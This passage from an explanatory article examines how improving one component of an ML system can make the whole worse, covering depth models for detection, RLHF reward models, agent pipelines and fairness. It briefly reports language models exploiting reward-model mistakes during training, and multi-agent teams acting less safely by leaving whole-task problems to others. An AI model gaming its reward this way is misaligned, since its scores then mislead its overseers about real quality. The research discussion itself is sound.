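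Some doubt remains because "Fixes That Fail" reports no official test scores. Also, if the depth models and the detectors were trained on the same images, the detectors learned from point clouds that were more accurate than those they were tested on. The size of that mismatch could differ between the two depth models, which could account for some of the difference in detection scores.

### Which depth model is the better one

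Yurong You and colleagues recommended training on depth error because distant objects were the main weakness of pseudo-LiDAR. Judged by depth error, the update in Wu and colleagues' experiment makes the model worse. It counts as an improvement only because Wu and colleagues chose disparity error as the test loss.

The main experiment in the earlier version used depth error as the test loss, so it treated the depth-trained model as the improvement and compared the models in the opposite direction. In that direction, the update helps the car detectors but hurts the pedestrian detectors trained only on nearby pedestrians. For example, Point-RCNN's pedestrian score falls from 34.20 to 30.53. Switching to either depth model therefore makes some detector worse.

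Both directions meet the definition of a self-defeating improvement, but in each case the new depth model is more accurate at some distances and less accurate at others. For cars, engineers could have seen the danger by checking the disparity error at each distance before connecting the new model. The same check would have misled them about the pedestrian detectors trained at all distances, because the error had fallen in exactly the range where the pedestrian score was measured. The pedestrian result is therefore more worrying, provided that it holds up in repeated runs.

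Better depth estimates can also improve detection consistently. Park and colleagues trained a single-camera depth model on increasing amounts of driving video, up to 15 million images, then adapted each version to KITTI and trained a car detector on that version's point clouds. They report in their supplementary material an "almost perfect linear relationship" between the accuracy of the depth estimates and the detection score.

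The two findings are compatible because the depth models improved in different ways. Park and colleagues kept the training objective the same and added data, which probably made the estimates better at most distances, although they don't report errors by distance. Wu and colleagues changed the objective, which improved the estimates for near points but worsened them for far ones. Kornblith and colleagues' image classifiers showed a similar contrast between networks trained with the same settings and those trained with different ones.

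The choice of metric matters here too. Park and colleagues measured depth error as a fraction of the true distance. Under this measure, the penalty for a one-pixel mistake grows in proportion to the distance, so distant points count for more than under disparity error but less than under plain depth error. They compared this measure only with car detection, so their straight line doesn't show that every detector using the same depth model would have improved.

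## What it means for AI systems in use

Developers now build many AI systems around language models, and researchers have reported two cases in which improving one part of such a system seemed to make the whole worse. One involves the reward models that score a language model's answers during training, and the other involves the separate steps of a customer-service agent. Both cases resemble a self-defeating improvement, but neither fits the 2021 definition exactly.

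### Reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. A language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score.

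A more accurate reward model may not always train a better language model. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained small language models to answer factual questions and got the best results with moderately accurate reward models. However, the models they used to judge the results were right only 70% to 78% of the time.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that accuracy did help. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then treated each in turn as correct and judged the others against it. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained with it by reinforcement learning was 0.64. They describe the link as weak because reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different language models.

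Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offered a mathematical explanation based on reward variance. For a given prompt,

reward variance = ½ × the average of (r(*y*) − r(*y′*))²,

where *y* and *y′* are two answers that the language model writes independently and r is the score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Reward variance depends on how far apart they are, and only answers that the language model is likely to write have much effect on it.

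Suppose a language model gives answer A half the time and answer B half the time. It almost never gives answer C, though C is the best answer and B is the worst. One reward model scores C at 1, A at 0.01 and B at 0. It ranks every pair correctly, but its reward variance is only about 0.000025 because it gives nearly the same score to the two answers the language model usually writes. A second reward model scores A at 1, B at 0 and C at −1. It gets two of the three pairs wrong, but its reward variance is 0.25, so training will quickly replace B with A.

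Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely, so it has little effect when all the likely answers score about the same. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If every prompt were like the one in the example, this minimum time would be about 22 times as long with the first reward model as with the second. The scores of likely answers can be arbitrarily close together without changing their order, so even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow.

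To test this, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using several reward models. A separate, high-quality reward model stood in for human judgment. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by moving the stand-in's scores closer together without changing their order. Multiplying all scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so they put every reward model on the same scale before comparing them:

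| Reward model | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's own answers | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on answers from an existing collection | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Perfectly accurate, scores moved together | 100% | 0.111 |
| Stand-in for human judgment | 100% | 0.256 |

The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance improved the language model more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, a learned reward model could even work better than the stand-in's scores, although those scores were also used to evaluate the results. With longer training, the gains from the learned reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse, as the language model learned to exploit their mistakes.

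A second experiment used four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters to train language models of up to 3 billion. The best reward model differed from one language model to another. High variance was not enough. The reward model with the highest variance was also inaccurate, and the language models trained on it earned higher scores from it without a matching rise in the stand-in's scores.

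This differs from the 2021 definition because a reward model supplies a training signal, while an upstream model supplies an input. If the signal counted as an arrow in the graph, switching to a more accurate reward model could meet both conditions. The developers would retrain the language model with the new scores, and it could still end up worse after the same amount of training.

The harm also has a different cause from most of those that Wu and colleagues describe. The scores contain the whole correct ranking, so no information is missing, but training uses the ranking too slowly, which theorists call optimization error. Wu and colleagues do not give this error its own term in their equations, though they mention an "imperfect optimizer" when they describe estimation error. Unlike lost information, this error might be repaired by longer training or by a reward model that spaces out the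 scores of likely answers.

The problem disappears if developers use only the reward model's ranking of answers. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this, and Wen and colleagues found that accuracy correlated more strongly with results in best-of-n sampling (0.75) than after reinforcement learning. The same new reward model could therefore improve results for a company that uses it to choose among finished answers but worsen them for one that trains on its scores.

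### Language-model agents

In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied an agent that handles a shop's customer requests in four steps, each a separate call to a language model. A query rewriter restates the request, a planner works out what the customer wants, a router chooses which software tool to use, and a response generator writes the reply. Another model rated each step's output against a reference answer, and Yoon and Kim combined the ratings into a failure index, where lower is better.

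To find the main source of failure, they replaced one step's output at a time with the reference answer and ran the later steps again. Replacing the router's output reduced the index most. They then tried to improve individual steps by adding five examples of past mistakes, with corrections, to that step's instructions:

| | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-32B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure index before any change | 3.687 | 3.533 | 3.601 |
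| Change with corrections for the router | +0.243 | +0.683 | −0.013 |
| Change with corrections for the query rewriter | −0.191 | −0.659 | −0.402 |
| Change with the router's output replaced | −2.007 | not tested | −1.795 |

Adding corrections to the router made the agent worse on two models and made almost no difference on the third. Adding them to the query rewriter lowered the index on all three, but none of these improvements was statistically significant on its own. The difference between correcting the router and correcting the rewriter was significant for GPT-4o mini and Qwen. The Qwen test covered only 49 tasks, and its correction examples came from GPT-4o mini's mistakes.

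Yoon and Kim's corrective examples seem to have made the router worse at its own job. With the examples in place, the router on GPT-4o mini chose the right tool in 33.3% of cases, down from 37.8%. On Qwen, the figure fell from 44.9% to 24.5%. This is a simpler explanation than the one Yoon and Kim suggest, which is that later steps adapt to the typical mistakes of earlier ones, so correcting the mistakes disrupts them. If so, the result does not meet the definition, which requires the upstream model to improve or at least hold steady.

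The agent improved greatly when the researchers improved the router's output by replacing it with the reference answer, though part of this gain is automatic because the index includes the router's own rating. Running the router on a stronger model, which was the closest test to an ordinary upgrade, barely changed the index. The researchers did not retrain the later steps or rewrite their instructions to suit the altered router. The study is therefore evidence that a well-meant repair can make an agent worse, but not that a better router harms an agent that has been adapted to it.

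### Why testing each part is not enough

In *QUIVER*, Nilayam and Nayak (2026) describe faults in two systems that the software company ServiceNow runs for its customers. Tests of single parts would have missed these faults. Nilayam and Nayak ran the same requests repeatedly and measured how much each part's output varied and how strongly a change in one part's output affected the next part's output.

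In one system, a reranker sorted search results before another model wrote the answer. Its output varied more than any other part's. On the researchers' scale, differences in an earlier model's output were associated with differences about nine times as large in the reranker's. The final model's output changed only about a third as much as the reranker's. The reranker would have done well on a standard test of ranking quality, but it was adding a lot of variation for little apparent benefit. When the team removed it, the answers improved, varied less and arrived sooner, though the paper does not say by how much.

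The other system's test data was out of date. The team had increased the search step's output from 10 text fragments to 20 without updating the reference answers, which made three later parts appear to perform badly. A team that replaces an upstream model could make the same mistake by testing downstream models on stored outputs from the old one.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that teams of AI agents often acted less safely than a single agent running on the same model, largely because each agent kept to its own subtask and left problems with the whole task to others. Because this effect came from combining models rather than improving one, it is not a self-defeating improvement.

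### Preventing the damage

Wu and colleagues suggest several preventive measures but do not test them. Some would restrict the form of an upstream model's output so that updating it changes less for the models that use it. One is calibration, which Chuan Guo and others studied in 2017. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. If the old and new versions are both calibrated, a rule such as "slow down if the detector is at least 80% sure" keeps its meaning.

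Calibration mainly protects downstream models that nobody retrains, since a retrained model can learn the new confidence scale. It may also reduce estimation error by leaving a retrained model less to relearn. But the usual calibration methods do not reduce upstream error, because they only adjust the confidence scale and cannot restore information that the upstream model has discarded.

Whitening has a similar limit. It transforms a model's features so that each has an average of zero and the same spread, and no two are correlated. This can make a downstream model easier to train, which again helps with estimation error. It does not reduce a linear classifier's approximation error, because the classifier could already draw the same boundaries using the original features. Whitened features can also still change, since rotating them produces a different set that is also whitened.

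Another proposal is positive-congruent training, which discourages a new model from making mistakes that the old one did not make. This could limit upstream compatibility error. In the earlier example with six groups of cases, it would have discouraged the new model's harmful mistake on group 3. But it would not have helped the fruit sorter, because the new upstream model there made no mistakes.

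Joint training is more direct. It can reduce both upstream error and approximation error, because the upstream model learns which information the downstream task needs and in what form. Wu and colleagues caution that downstream tasks may conflict, and the practical obstacles that lead teams to train models separately still apply.

Systems built around language models have a further obstacle, because backpropagation cannot pass through a web search or a program that runs code. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 methods that try to get around this. One, TextGrad, has a language model criticize the system's final answer and turn the criticism into suggested changes to each part's instructions. Another, DSPy, collects examples from runs that went well and adds them to the instructions. Lee and colleagues note that the methods based on written criticism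 have little theory behind them and can be expensive to run.

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, give each part a target that reflects the performance of the whole system. (The first author is Shirley Wu, not Ruihan Wu.) The method works as follows:

1. Run the system up to one part and generate two alternative outputs from that part.
2. Run the rest of the system on each alternative to see which gives the better final result.
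3. Train a scoring model for that part to prefer the better alternative.
4. Adjust the part to earn higher scores, and keep the change only if the whole system does better on a small validation set.
5. Update the scoring models with fresh comparisons, because a change to one part alters which outputs are useful from the others.

OPTIMAS improved all five systems in the tests. For example, accuracy on medical questions rose from 57.5% to 69.1%. DSPy did well on some of the same systems but lowered the score on two. On a product-recommendation task, accuracy fell from 21.2% to 18.2%, although a drop that small could be due to chance. The scoring models picked the output that led to the better final result 78% of the time on average, while a general-purpose language model given the same task was right about half the time.

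OPTIMAS scores an output by what the rest of the system does with it, so the score reflects every error term at once, and an engineer doesn't have to know which term would rise. But the method needs a single measure of the whole system's performance, which the driving experiment didn't have.

Shirley Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, OPTIMAS reaches a point where no change to a single part would help, though changing two parts together still might. For example, a method that accepts only single changes that improve the whole system would reject each repair to the two models that confused the digits 1 and 7, even though the two repairs together improved it.

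The final check in OPTIMAS is useful without the rest of the method. Before adopting a new upstream model, a downstream team can retrain its own model on the new outputs, compare the results on its own task, and keep the old upstream model if the new results are worse. This protects against a rise in any of the error terms, but running both versions costs money, and an outside supplier may withdraw the old one.

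### Fairness

Wu and colleagues close with an open question: can making an upstream model fairer make the models that depend on it less fair? An invented example shows that it can. An upstream model grades loan applicants from 1 to 3, and a lender offers a loan to everyone with a 2 or a 3. The lender measures fairness by comparing the share of each of two groups that gets an offer. A downstream model selects applicants for a cheaper loan, and its best rule, before and after retraining, is to accept only those with a 3. Each group has 100 applicants:

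| Grade | Group A, old model | Group B, old model | Group A, new model | Group B, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 |

With the old model, 60 people in group A and 40 in group B get an offer. The new model closes this gap, with 50 offers in each group. But the cheaper loan used to go to 20 people in each group, and now it goes to 30 in group A and 10 in group B. The upstream measure treated a 2 and a 3 the same, although the downstream choice of loan depended only on the difference between them.

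Fairness research has found a similar problem in systems that combine several components. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that classifiers that are each fair do not necessarily make a fair system, and that seemingly unfair ones can sometimes be combined into a fair system. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (2019) notes that making one component of a recommender system fairer does not guarantee a fairer result. It proposes simulating the repaired component and measuring the whole system's fairness before making the change in the real system.

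Later work suggests that much depends on the downstream team. In the experiments in *AI Supply Chains* (2025), the downstream team could fine-tune the model in a way that undid the upstream developer's fairness constraint, whatever its kind or strength. The upstream choice still mattered because it added trade-offs between the criteria for judging the downstream model. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) examines a related case, where a data supplier alters a dataset to make it fairer before others train models on it. It gives conditions that guarantee fairer downstream models, but some popular kinds of model, such as those based on decision trees, may not meet them.
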